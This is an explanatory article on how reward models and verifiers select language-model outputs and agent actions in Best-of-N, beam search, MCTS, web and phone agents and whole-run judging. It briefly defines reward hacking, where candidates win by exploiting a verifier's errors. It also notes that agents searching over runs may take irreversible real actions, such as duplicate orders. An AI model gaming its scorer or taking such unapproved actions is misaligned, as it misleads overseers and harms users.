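# Reward-model and verifier-guided search: when an external score chooses what a language model does

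## What does it mean for a score to drive a decision?

Verifier-guided search is a family of methods for improving a language model's answers without retraining it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a separate scorer gives each a number, and a fixed rule uses the numbers to pick the answer the user receives. Researchers developed these methods largely on mathematics problems, but they can also be used to choose a line of code or an agent's next action.

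The language model in such a system is the *generator*, and it proposes *candidates*, which may be complete answers, single reasoning steps or actions. The *verifier* scores them. It can be a neural network trained to grade, a second language model prompted to grade, a test suite that runs candidate programs, or a proof checker. A *reward model* is a verifier trained, usually on human preferences, to give a whole output a single number. The *selection rule* uses the scores to make a choice.

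The simplest selection rule is *Best-of-N*. The generator samples N complete candidates for a prompt *x*, the verifier gives each candidate *y* a score *s*, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score:

$$i^{*} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} s(x, y_i)$$

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, write the rule in this form and add that the system needs a way to break ties and a fallback for when no candidate contains a usable answer. Best-of-N generates candidates independently and scores them only after all of them are complete. Beam search and tree search score candidates while they are still unfinished.

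Hariri and colleagues also separate programmatic checks, such as running a program against tests, from learned evaluators. They treat a learned evaluator as a proxy whose validity depends on its training and on how the system uses it. The proxy stands in for the *true reward*, the quality that the score should predict, such as correctness or success at the task.

### Origins

Sampling many outputs and ranking them predates the use of "verifier" in this sense. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) gave the method its present shape by applying it to grade-school mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned a generator on word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second network, the verifier, to predict these marks. For each new problem,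 the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model using a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer.

Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that some solutions reach the right number by bad reasoning but are still labelled correct in the training data. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared two ways of labelling the steps of a solution. Under outcome supervision, every step gets the label of the final answer, so the verifier learns to estimate the chance that the solution will reach the correct answer. A verifier that makes this estimate for a partial solution is called a *value model*. Under process supervision, human annotators mark the first major mistake, and the verifier,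 called a *process reward model* (PRM), learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct.

The outcome-supervised and process-supervised verifiers led to similar error rates on final answers. With a majority vote over 96 samples per problem and no verifier, the system got 22.3% of the problems wrong. The outcome-supervised verifier reduced that to 14.8%, and the process-supervised one to 14.1%.

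*Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (OpenAI, 2023), by Karl Cobbe, Hunter Lightman and others, reported a clearer gap between process and outcome supervision on the harder problems of the MATH dataset. The process-supervised reward model picked correct solutions more often at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the result would apply beyond mathematics.

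### Four candidates

Suppose that a generator writes four solutions to one mathematics problem and a verifier scores them.

| Candidate | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | No |
| B | 0.88 | Yes |
| C | 0.60 | Yes |
| D | 0.35 | No |

Best-of-N returns A. If A's score were lowered to 0.85 and nothing else changed, B would have the highest score and the system would return B. The user would get a different answer even though the four texts were the same. The score is therefore a cause of the choice, and it led to a wrong answer when two correct ones were available.

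Most changes to the scores would not have changed the result. The system would still return A if A dropped to 0.89 or D rose to 0.80. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring candidate, so the result here depends on a margin of 0.03. It doesn't help that the correct candidates score higher on average than the wrong ones (0.74 against 0.63).

The selection rule also affects which answer is chosen. Uesato and colleagues mostly used a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all candidates that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. If the problem has a single right answer, B and C agree on it and their scores total 1.48. A and D would total only 1.26 even if they made the same mistake. The weighted vote therefore returns B without any change to the scores. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, this rule reduced their fine-tuned model's final-answer error by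 only about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scoring candidate.

A's being wrong does not show that the 0.91 is false. If the number is a probability of correctness, about nine in every hundred candidates with that score should be wrong, and A may be one of them. Only a record of many scores and outcomes can show whether the verifier is accurate. Choosing A was still a mistake, and such mistakes occur in practice. In one example from Cobbe and colleagues, a pile of schoolbooks weighs 17 pounds in total, but the solution that their largest verifier ranked first gives 15.

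### Drivers and readouts

A *decision-driving score* helps cause a choice, so changing the score can change the choice. A *post-hoc readout* is a number reported about a choice that it played no part in making.

The same verifier can produce a score that drives a decision or one that is only a readout. Suppose the generator writes only candidate A, and the system sends A straight to the user and stores the verifier's score of 0.91 in a log file. The score is then a readout, because the user would still get A if someone deleted the score or changed it to 0.10. Whether a score drives a decision depends on where it sits in the system, which can't be determined from the number alone.

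Much of what researchers measure in language models is like a log file, in that it records what the model is doing without affecting it. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether a model is about to call a statement true, from the model's internal activations. Removing the probe doesn't change the model's answers. It is harder to tell whether the model uses the information that the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the information and observing the model's behaviour. They found no correlation between how well a probe predicts a property and how much the task depends on that property.

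In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and split its activations into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how closely they align with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped about 6%, even though this changed the probe's output the most, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. These results come from one model and one task, so the effect sizes may not hold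 for others.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers, a type of image model, that count objects. It reports that some middle-layer activations influence the count even though a probe can barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe reads the count well from activations that no longer affect the answer.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed models a multiple-choice question with the answer they had already given, and asked how confident they were. The rating came too late to affect the answer, so with respect to that answer it is a readout. In a further experiment, one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, could decline to answer, and adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to its activations changed how often it did so. It abstained on 66.5% of questions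 under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high.

The stated number reported the model's confidence, while the internal state behind it had a large effect on behaviour. The evidence for a pure effect of confidence is a little weaker than those two percentages suggest. Kumaran and colleagues built the pattern from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so some of the effect may have come from acting directly on the option to abstain. Their analysis attributes about 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice.

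Best-of-N does not require this kind of intervention, because the score is an ordinary number outside the generator. Anyone with access to the system can change the score, rerun the selection rule and see which output it picks.

### Three questions in the word "faithful"

That openness makes it tempting to call the score a faithful account of the decision. In research on interpretability the word has a fairly settled meaning. For Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and they keep this apart from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They also warn that when someone presents a model as "inherently interpretable", this is a claim that still needs checking. A verifier's score deserves the same caution, because calling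 it faithful runs together three questions:

- Does the score cause the choice?
- How much of the behaviour does the score decide?
- Is the score accurate about the thing that people take it to measure?

In the four-candidate example, the edit to A's score proves that the score caused the system's choice. This proof does not depend on which candidates are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of an explanation's faithfulness should never use the right answers, since an explanation ought to work just as well for a model's mistakes. A's score of 0.91 explains why the system returned A, and it would explain this equally well if A were correct.

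A score can decide more or less of what a model outputs. In the example, the verifier chose among four texts that the generator had written. If all four had been wrong, no scores could have led to a correct answer. The generator's *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct, therefore limits the accuracy that selection can achieve. If all four candidates had given the same answer in different words, the score would have decided little more than the wording. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for grading faithfulness on a scale instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful, and a scale is also the better fit here.

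A score's accuracy depends on what it is taken to measure. Cobbe and colleagues show a solution that reaches the right final answer through faulty reasoning, and their verifier gave it a low score. That score is wrong as a prediction of whether the final answer is correct, which is what the training labels recorded, but it is right as a judgement of the reasoning, which is why Cobbe and colleagues describe it as correct.

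A *faithful metric* is a score that causes the choice and is accurate in the sense people take it to describe that choice. This standard is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it also takes the true reward into account. The 0.91 meets the first condition. If a user reads it as "this is the solution most likely to be correct", whether it meets the second depends on the verifier's record over many problems.

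A score can fall short of the standard through *decoupling*, which takes two forms. In the first, the score separates from the true reward, so candidates get higher scores without being any better. When they do so by exploiting the verifier's errors, this is usually called *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation*. In the second, the decision is mostly made before the score is applied. For example, if nearly all of a generator's candidates give the same answer, even a perfectly accurate score has almost no effect on which answer is chosen.

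## How do search methods turn scores into actions?

In the four-candidate example, the verifier scored only finished answers. Hariri and colleagues call this leaf-level scaling, because finished answers are the leaves on the tree of all texts the generator could write. In prefix-level scaling, the system scores unfinished answers, or prefixes, and uses the scores to decide which of them the generator continues. Leaf-level scores can change only which text the user gets, while prefix-level scores also affect what the generator writes. Many systems combine the two, searching over prefixes first and then choosing among the finished answers.

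### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N uses the scores only at the last step, when the system picks the highest-scoring answer. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves that choice unchanged because it preserves the order of the candidates. Squaring the example's scores turns 0.91, 0.88, 0.60 and 0.35 into 0.83, 0.77, 0.36 and 0.12, and the system still returns A. Similarly, a verifier that badly overstates every probability will pick the same answers as an accurate one, as long as it puts the candidates in the same order.

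The generator's sampling also shapes the result. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the probability of each output, assuming that no two answers have the same score:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = n \, Q_x(r(x,y))^{n-1} \, \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

In this formula, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the generator's own probability of writing answer *y*, and $Q_x$ is the share of the generator's answers that score no higher than *y*. The score affects the result only through this percentile. With four samples, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 2.9 times as likely as in a single sample, and an answer at the median becomes half as likely. The multiplier cannot exceed *n*, so an answer that the generator almost never writes stays rare however high its score.

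Some verifiers only pass or fail a candidate. According to Hariri and colleagues, the system then usually keeps the candidates that pass, ranks them by a second signal such as a learned score, and uses a fallback if none pass. If ten of sixteen candidate programs pass a test suite, for example, the system uses the second signal to choose among those ten.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the last step of Best-of-N with a weighted lottery. After the verifier has scored the *n* candidates, the system returns candidate *i* with probability

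$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\lambda)}{\exp(s_1/\lambda) + \dots + \exp(s_n/\lambda)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the candidate's score, and the temperature λ controls how strongly the lottery favours high scores. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary Best-of-N. As λ grows, the draw approaches a uniform one, and the system behaves as if it had no verifier. For the four candidates, the chances are:

| Candidate | Score | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
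|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.91 | 95% | 56% | 31% |
| B (correct) | 0.88 | 5% | 41% | 30% |
| C (correct) | 0.60 | under 1% | 3% | 22% |
| D (wrong) | 0.35 | under 1% | under 1% | 17% |

At λ = 0.1 the system returns a correct answer about 44% of the time, while Best-of-N never does. Random selection helps here only because the top-scoring candidate, A, is wrong. If A were correct, Best-of-N would always return it, and random selection would be less accurate.

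The softmax uses the differences between scores as well as their order. Adding 0.05 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but squaring the scores raises A's chance at λ = 0.1 from 56% to 63%. As the number of samples grows, the chance of choosing each output approaches the generator's probability for that output multiplied by $\exp(s/\lambda)$, rescaled so that the total is one.

The weighted vote, which chose B and C's answer in the example, also depends on the magnitudes of the scores. Raising every score to its fifth power keeps the candidates in the same order, but A then has 0.62 and B and C together have 0.61, so the vote switches to A's answer, which is wrong.

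### From step scores to one number

A process reward model complicates all of these rules because it returns one score per step. *VersaPRM* (2025) writes the output for a solution of *k* steps as a vector of *k* scores between 0 and 1. The system must reduce this vector to one number before it can rank whole solutions. Common choices are the last score, the minimum, the average, the product and the geometric mean (the *k*-th root of the product).

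These rules can give different results for the same scores. Suppose one solution has three steps, scored 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95, and another has six steps, each scored 0.90.

| Rule | Three-step solution | Six-step solution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.95 | 0.90 | Three-step |
| Product | 0.63 | 0.53 | Three-step |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.90 | Six-step |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.90 | Six-step |
| Geometric mean | 0.86 | 0.90 | Six-step |

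Multiplying the step scores tends to lower the total for longer solutions, since every extra step with a score below 1 reduces the product. Taking the minimum means a single weak step can lower the score of the whole solution. Using only the last score ignores an earlier weak step unless the PRM's final score reflects it.

The best way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that taking the product or minimum is reasonable when each score is the probability that its step is correct. But some PRMs learn from sampled continuations, so each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Multiplying these scores counts the same forecast several times. If such a PRM gives 0.90 after each of six steps, its final forecast is 0.90, and the product, 0.53, has no useful meaning.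 The paper found that using the last score worked significantly better for these PRMs, but worse for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a judging model. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had reported a similar pattern, in which the last score did poorly with a PRM trained on human step labels and much better with others.

The rule sometimes makes little difference to accuracy. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product when choosing among eight solutions from each of three generators. Average accuracy was 40.7% with the last score and 40.6% with the product for the first generator, 24.7% and 23.7% for the second, and 42.1% with both rules for the third. Two rules with similar average accuracy may still choose different solutions, either because those solutions have the same final answer or because each rule succeeds on some problems where the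 other fails.

*StrictPRMBench* (2026) therefore treats the step scorer, the rule that combines its scores and the final selector as separate components, and tests how the choice changes when steps are missing from a solution. In the example above, deleting two steps from the six-step solution would raise its product from 0.53 to 0.66 if the other scores stayed the same, which would put it ahead of its rival. Its geometric mean would stay at 0.90. In pools of 32 solutions, the choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of model checkpoint and benchmark. The benchmark does not establish that a more stable rule gives more accurate answers.

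The rule for combining step scores also determines whether correcting a score has any effect. *Grounding the Score* (2026) adjusts the size of step scores after checking each step's claims about what an image shows. One rule it considers uses the share of steps with a positive score, so cutting a step's score from 0.9 to 0.2 would change nothing. The paper uses the geometric mean, which falls when a score is cut, and reports that it gives the best or nearly the best results across generators and benchmarks.

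Systems can combine each solution's step scores into one score and then vote. *SCAN* (2025) takes the minimum step score of each solution and adds these minimums across solutions with the same answer. This gave better results than returning the single solution with the highest minimum. *Rewarding Graph Reasoning Process makes LLMs more Generalized Reasoners* (2025) uses the same kind of vote with either the last or the minimum score. Because each of these is a single step's score, an increasing transformation of the step scores cannot change which solution ranks highest, but it can change which answer wins a vote, since the vote adds scores across solutions.

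### Searching through unfinished answers

Best-of-N is inefficient when a solution needs many correct steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. Four complete attempts have only a 0.4% chance of including a flawless solution. If the system instead samples four versions of each step, and a perfect verifier picks a correct version whenever one exists, the chance rises to 52%. Both methods generate forty steps. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a related idealised case, in which rewards add up over independent symbols, and finds that choosing among whole blocks becomes inefficient as the blocks get longer. The paper acknowledges that real text breaks both assumptions, and real verifiers make mistakes.

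**Beam search** applies the idea while keeping several partial solutions alive. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes a version guided by a PRM:

1. The generator samples *K* candidates for the first step.
2. The PRM scores them.
3. The system keeps the *b* candidates with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. The generator writes continuations of the survivors, *K* in total, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.
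5. A final rule, such as Best-of-N or a vote, chooses among them.

Beam search applies the score after every step, and each cut depends only on how the candidates in the current pool rank. Suppose that *K* is 4, *b* is 2, and the first steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The system drops the third candidate, and no later score can bring it back, even if it was the only one that led to the right answer. If it had scored 0.85, it would have replaced the second candidate, and the generator would have written solutions that otherwise never exist. Testing the effect of a score in beam search therefore requires running the generator again, whereas with Best-of-N one can just rerun the selection rule on saved texts.

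*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* also describes lookahead search, in which the generator writes up to *k* further steps from each candidate and the search keeps or drops the candidate based on the PRM's score at the end of that preview. Ordinary beam search is the case where *k* is zero. A preview should make the scores more accurate if the PRM is good, but generating text that is then discarded takes extra compute.

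Beam search is harder to analyse than Best-of-N because each cut changes the pool of candidates for the next one. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out this dependence and adds that the scores guiding the cuts often don't correspond to any single objective for the whole answer.

**Best-first search** keeps every unexplored state in a priority queue, including the lower-scoring ones. At each step, it removes the highest-scoring state, expands it and adds the resulting states to the queue. If a promising line turns out badly, the search returns to an older state. Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025) say in *LLM-First Search* that the method tends to over-commit to states that look good early on.

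The search again needs only the order of the scores, but now it compares states at different depths. If the score is a product of step scores, it can only stay the same or fall as a solution grows, so the search keeps returning to short prefixes. A\* search, an older, related method, ranks states by the cost of reaching them plus an estimate of the remaining cost. A stopping threshold makes the search depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. If the verifier halved all its scores, the queue would stay in the same order, but a search that stops at the first state above 0.9 would behave differently.

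**Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS) uses scores to build up statistics about each branch. It came out of computer Go and became a core part of AlphaGo. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe four phases, which the algorithm repeats many times:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the algorithm moves down the tree, choosing a branch at each node by the rule below.
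2. *Expansion.* At the edge of the tree, the generator proposes new steps, which become new nodes.
3. *Simulation.* The generator continues from a new node and the system scores the outcome. Many language-model systems skip the continuation and ask a value model to score the node directly.
4. *Backpropagation.* The algorithm updates the visit counts and average values of all the nodes on the path back to the root.

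The selection rule is called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. For each action *a* that is possible in the current state, the algorithm works out a total, and it takes the action with the highest one:

$$U_a = \bar{v}_a + c \sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{m_a}}$$

Here $\bar{v}_a$ is the estimated value of the action, usually the average of the scores found below it. *m* is the number of visits to the state, and $m_a$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried the action there. The second term is an exploration bonus, weighted by the constant *c*, that is larger for actions the algorithm has rarely tried.

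Suppose MCTS has visited a state 20 times. One action has an average value of 0.70 after 15 tries, and another has 0.55 after 5. With *c* = 1, the totals are 1.15 and 1.32, so MCTS chooses the second action despite its lower average. With *c* = 0.1, they are 0.74 and 0.63, so it chooses the first. If the verifier's scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the first action would win even with *c* = 1, by 7.45 to 6.27. Rescaling the scores can therefore change which action MCTS explores, although it doesn't change which answer Best-of-N selects.

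The value of *c* can affect performance in practice. Herr and colleagues ran MCTS with GPT-4o on number puzzles and Sudoku, changing only *c*. Their summary measure of win rates was 7.20 with *c* = 0.5, 5.39 with *c* = 1 and 5.38 with *c* = 2.5. Most of the difference between the first two settings came from 4×4 Sudoku. They used a variant called PUCT, which also weights the bonus by the generator's estimate of how likely each action is to be right. The generator therefore influences the search both by proposing actions and by affecting which ones the search explores.

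Search methods also differ in how they pass scores up the tree. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists averaging as typical for mathematics and taking the maximum as typical for code, where one program that passes its tests is enough. A branch whose three leaves score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 averages 0.4, so it loses to a branch with three leaves at 0.5 under averaging but wins under the maximum. Some systems first combine several verifiers' scores into one value. AlphaLLM, for example, takes a weighted sum of a value model's estimate, a process reward and an outcome reward, so the weights also affect which action is chosen.

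When the search ends, the system needs a rule for choosing an action. AlphaGo played the move its search had visited most often. Under that rule, scores affect the final choice only by influencing visit counts, which also depend on the exploration bonus and the generator's prior.

| Method | Where the score enters | What it uses | What else shapes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Once, on finished answers | Order | Generator's samples, N, tie rule |
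| Soft Best-of-N | Once, on finished answers | Differences between scores | λ and a random draw |
| Weighted vote | Once, on finished answers | Sums of scores | How many candidates share an answer |
| Beam search | After each step | Order within the current pool | *K*, *b*, new samples from the generator |
| Best-first search | Each time the search picks a state | Order across the queue, and level if there is a threshold | Search budget, number of branches |
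| MCTS | At each new node, then through averages | Magnitudes | Visit counts, *c*, generator's prior |

### Scoring web pages

When the generator is an agent, a candidate can be a click or a purchase, and a search may have to carry it out to see its result. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a best-first search that does this on working copies of shopping, forum and classified-ad sites.

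Their agent takes the page at the front of the queue and scores it with a value model, which is GPT-4o prompted with the task, screenshots, earlier actions and the current address. The model rates the task as complete (1), incomplete but on track (0.5) or failing (0), and the agent averages 20 of these ratings. If the average reaches a threshold, or the search has examined 20 pages, the agent goes to the best page found so far. Otherwise the generator produces 20 suggested next actions, and the agent tries up to five of the most frequent ones and adds the resulting pages to the queue. To abandon a bad path, it resets the site and replays the actions that led to an earlier page.

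The system uses the score to choose which page to expand, when to stop and which page to end on. The score does not determine the order of pages from the same parent, because the system saves time by giving each new page its parent's score until it examines that page. The ranking also depends on the number assigned to each of the three labels. A page gets 0.5 if all 20 judgements are "on track", and also if ten are "success" and ten are "failure". If "on track" counted for 0.3, the page with split judgements would rank higher.

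Search raised the GPT-4o agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. These are historical results. Even then, Koh and colleagues listed an agent called AgentOccam at 43.1% on WebArena, which it reached mainly through better-designed inputs. Their comparison of value models has aged better, because the generator and the search stayed the same throughout. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the success rates were:

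| Value model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, average of 20 judgements | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 judgements | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 judgements | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

Averaging 20 judgements instead of using one added 8.5 percentage points with the same model. A single judgement can take only three values, so ties are common, while an average of 20 can take 41 values and is less noisy.

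Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, tested a simpler agent on the shopping benchmark WebShop. At each page, the generator proposes actions, a value model scores them, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the generator, the success rate on 500 tasks was 26.4% when Llama 3.1 8B scored the actions and 40.6% when GPT-4o did. Replacing the generator with GPT-4o hardly changed either figure (25.8% and 40.8%). Training the small Llama model to predict the result of the next action before scoring a state raised the success rate from 26.4% to 36.6%. All of these rates allow three attempts per task, so they overstate the success rate for a single attempt.

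### Scoring actions on a phone

V-Droid, a phone agent, gives the verifier a larger role in choosing actions. Most agents ask a language model what to do next, but *V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a phone screen has only about 20 interactive elements on average, so a program can list the possible actions.

At each step, the agent applies fixed rules to the screen's underlying structure to list every available click, long press, scroll and text entry. It adds a few actions that are always possible, such as going back or declaring the task complete. The verifier, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, receives one prompt per action asking whether that action would help with the task. The agent computes each action's score from the probabilities that the verifier's first output token is "Yes" or "No", then carries out the action with the highest score. If that action is to type text,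 open an app or answer the user, a language model first fills in the details. In a sample of 2,000 real tasks, 12.4% of actions needed this extra step.

No language model proposes the actions here, so the agent uses the score to choose from nearly every action possible on the phone. It still cannot take an action that the rules fail to list, and the verifier does not affect the text that the agent types.

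V-Droid completed 59.5% of tasks on AndroidWorld, 38.3% on AndroidLab and 49% on MobileAgentBench. Dai and colleagues kept the apps from the last two benchmarks out of the training data. Listing the options was far from enough to produce these results. Without the special training, the same Llama model completed no AndroidWorld tasks, and GPT-4 in the verifier's role completed 34.5%.

The training compares the correct action at a step with each of the others and minimises

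$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\tau(\alpha^{+}) - \tau(\alpha^{-})\big)\right]$$

where τ is the score, α⁺ the correct action, α⁻ a wrong one and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores appears, so adding a constant to both has no effect on the loss. This suits an agent that acts on the highest score, but it means that a score of, say, 3.0 says little about whether the action will work.

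When several actions had similar scores, the top one was more likely to be wrong, and Dai and colleagues used this to decide which steps a human annotator should check. In their last round of data collection, a simple cut-off on the spread of the scores predicted with 71% accuracy whether the step was right. When the agent runs on its own, it takes the top-scoring action even if the runner-up scored almost as high. It has no search tree to return to, so Dai and colleagues trained it to undo mistakes, for example by pressing "back".

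### Choosing among whole runs

An agent can also attempt the entire task several times before one run is chosen. This is Best-of-N applied to runs instead of answers. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) developed such a system, now called Behavior Judge, in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. A run can contain a hundred screenshots, so a language model first condenses it into a short account of what each action changed on the screen. A second model reads the accounts of all the runs together and picks one run, as in a multiple-choice question.

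The judge compares runs and gives no scores, so adding a third run may change how it ranks the other two. When a verifier scores each run separately, adding an eleventh run cannot change the order of the first ten.

On 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, a single GPT-5 run succeeded 62.6% of the time, and picking from ten runs raised this to 69.9%. In the February 2026 version of the work, picking from five GPT-5 runs and five Claude Opus 4.5 runs reached 72.6%, just above the human success rate of 72.36%. On AndroidWorld, picking from three GPT-5 runs raised the success rate from 68.1% to 71.6%. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

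Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried a judge that scored each run separately from 1 to 5, with ties broken at random. With ten runs from the smaller GPT-5 Mini, this judge reached 50.4%, barely above the 49.8% of a single run, while the judge that compared runs reached 60.2%. They conclude that runs need direct comparison. Ties could also explain the gap, because ten runs on a five-point scale must share some scores, and the choice is random whenever two or more share the top score. The two judges also worked from different descriptions of the runs, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

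The judge's own accuracy is harder to measure because the benchmark's scripts sometimes reject valid solutions. On the 159 tasks where some of ten GPT-5 runs succeeded and others failed, the judge picked a successful run 78.4% of the time according to the scripts. The researchers raised that figure to 92.8% after manually reviewing the picks that the scripts had marked wrong. They didn't review the picks marked correct, so the review could only raise the figure. Some of the remaining errors came from the format of the accounts, as the judge tended to prefer runs with many visible actions over runs in which a program had done the same work in one step.

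Researchers disagree about whether to choose between actions during a run or between finished runs. Koh and colleagues found that picking the best of several finished runs levelled off at a 30% success rate after about seven runs, while tree search with the same value model reached 37%. *Agent Alpha* (2026), which presents a tree-search system for computer use, adds that separate runs take a lot of compute and don't share what they find. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue against choosing at every step, because it ties the agent to its current plan and can make it miss an easier route. They used stronger models and a judge that compares runs, so their result does not contradict Koh's.

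Choosing among finished runs also has practical drawbacks. In the OSWorld experiments, a run with GPT-5 cost $0.72 on average and judging ten of them cost $0.03, so nearly all the money went on runs that the system then discarded. Every run must also start from the same state, which is easy with copies of a virtual machine but much harder with a live email account or shopping cart. Tree search has a similar problem because it tries actions before scoring them. Koh and colleagues suggest a classifier that blocks irreversible actions during the search. A judge of whole runs has less opportunity to prevent such actions because it sees the runs only after they end. If ten runs each place an order on a real website, the other nine orders remain in place after the judge picks the best run.

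## How much of the choice does the score decide?

A verifier can pick only from what the generator has written, so both shape the result. One way to separate their contributions is to measure how much the system's outputs differ from what the generator would produce without selection. Another is to replace the score and see how the results change.

### Distance from the generator

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far Best-of-N shifts the distribution of answers from the generator's own. Each answer has one probability under Best-of-N and another under the generator alone. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, taken over the answers that Best-of-N returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that selection has not changed the distribution.

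For Best-of-N the divergence depends only on *N*, as long as no two samples ever have the same score. Let *u* be a sample's quantile, meaning the share of the generator's answers that score lower. For a single sample, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *N* samples falls below *u* only if all of them do, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density of the selected answer's quantile, $N u^{N-1}$, and the divergence follows:

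$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The second term appears because log *u* averages −1/*N* for the selected answer.

| N | KL divergence | Typical rise in a returned answer's probability | Chance of outscoring a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.9 times | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 6.3 times | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 24 times | 98% |

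The third column is the geometric mean of the rise. The last column is *N*/(*N* + 1), and it uses the verifier's own scores, so it doesn't show that the answers are better.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many researchers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It overstates the divergence when the generator can write the same answer twice, even if every distinct answer has its own score. In their example, a generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and the verifier prefers 1. With 16 samples, the system almost always returns 1. The formula gives a divergence of 1.84 nats, but the actual divergence is about 0.69 nats (log 2), which more samples cannot raise further.

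For long answers the error is usually tiny. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2*N*(*N* − 1)δ, which for 16 samples and a δ of one in a million is less than 0.0005 nats. The error can be larger for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already noticeably too high at about 20 samples.

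The selection rule changes the divergence too. Suppose the system keeps sampling until a candidate's score passes a threshold that one candidate in 16 passes. It writes 16 candidates on average, the same number as Best-of-16, but its divergence is log 16, or 2.77 nats. Beirami and colleagues found that Best-of-N gives a better win rate for a given divergence, while the threshold rule raises the reward more for a given amount of sampling.

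All these figures measure departure from the generator, not the quality or importance of the decision. A verifier that ranked answers alphabetically would also produce 3.17 nats at *N* = 64, and so could one choosing among 64 wordings of the same email. A more important decision can produce fewer nats. If an agent would delete a file half the time and ask permission otherwise, a verifier that always makes it ask produces only 0.69 nats.

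### Choosing at every step

The divergence grows much faster when the verifier is used to select every step. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each step the generator writes eight versions and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Each choice contributes log 8 − 7/8, or 1.20 nats. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithms add and the total is about 12 nats.

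Best-of-8 on complete solutions also generates 80 steps, but its divergence is only 1.2 nats. Best-of-N would need roughly 460,000 complete solutions to reach 12 nats.

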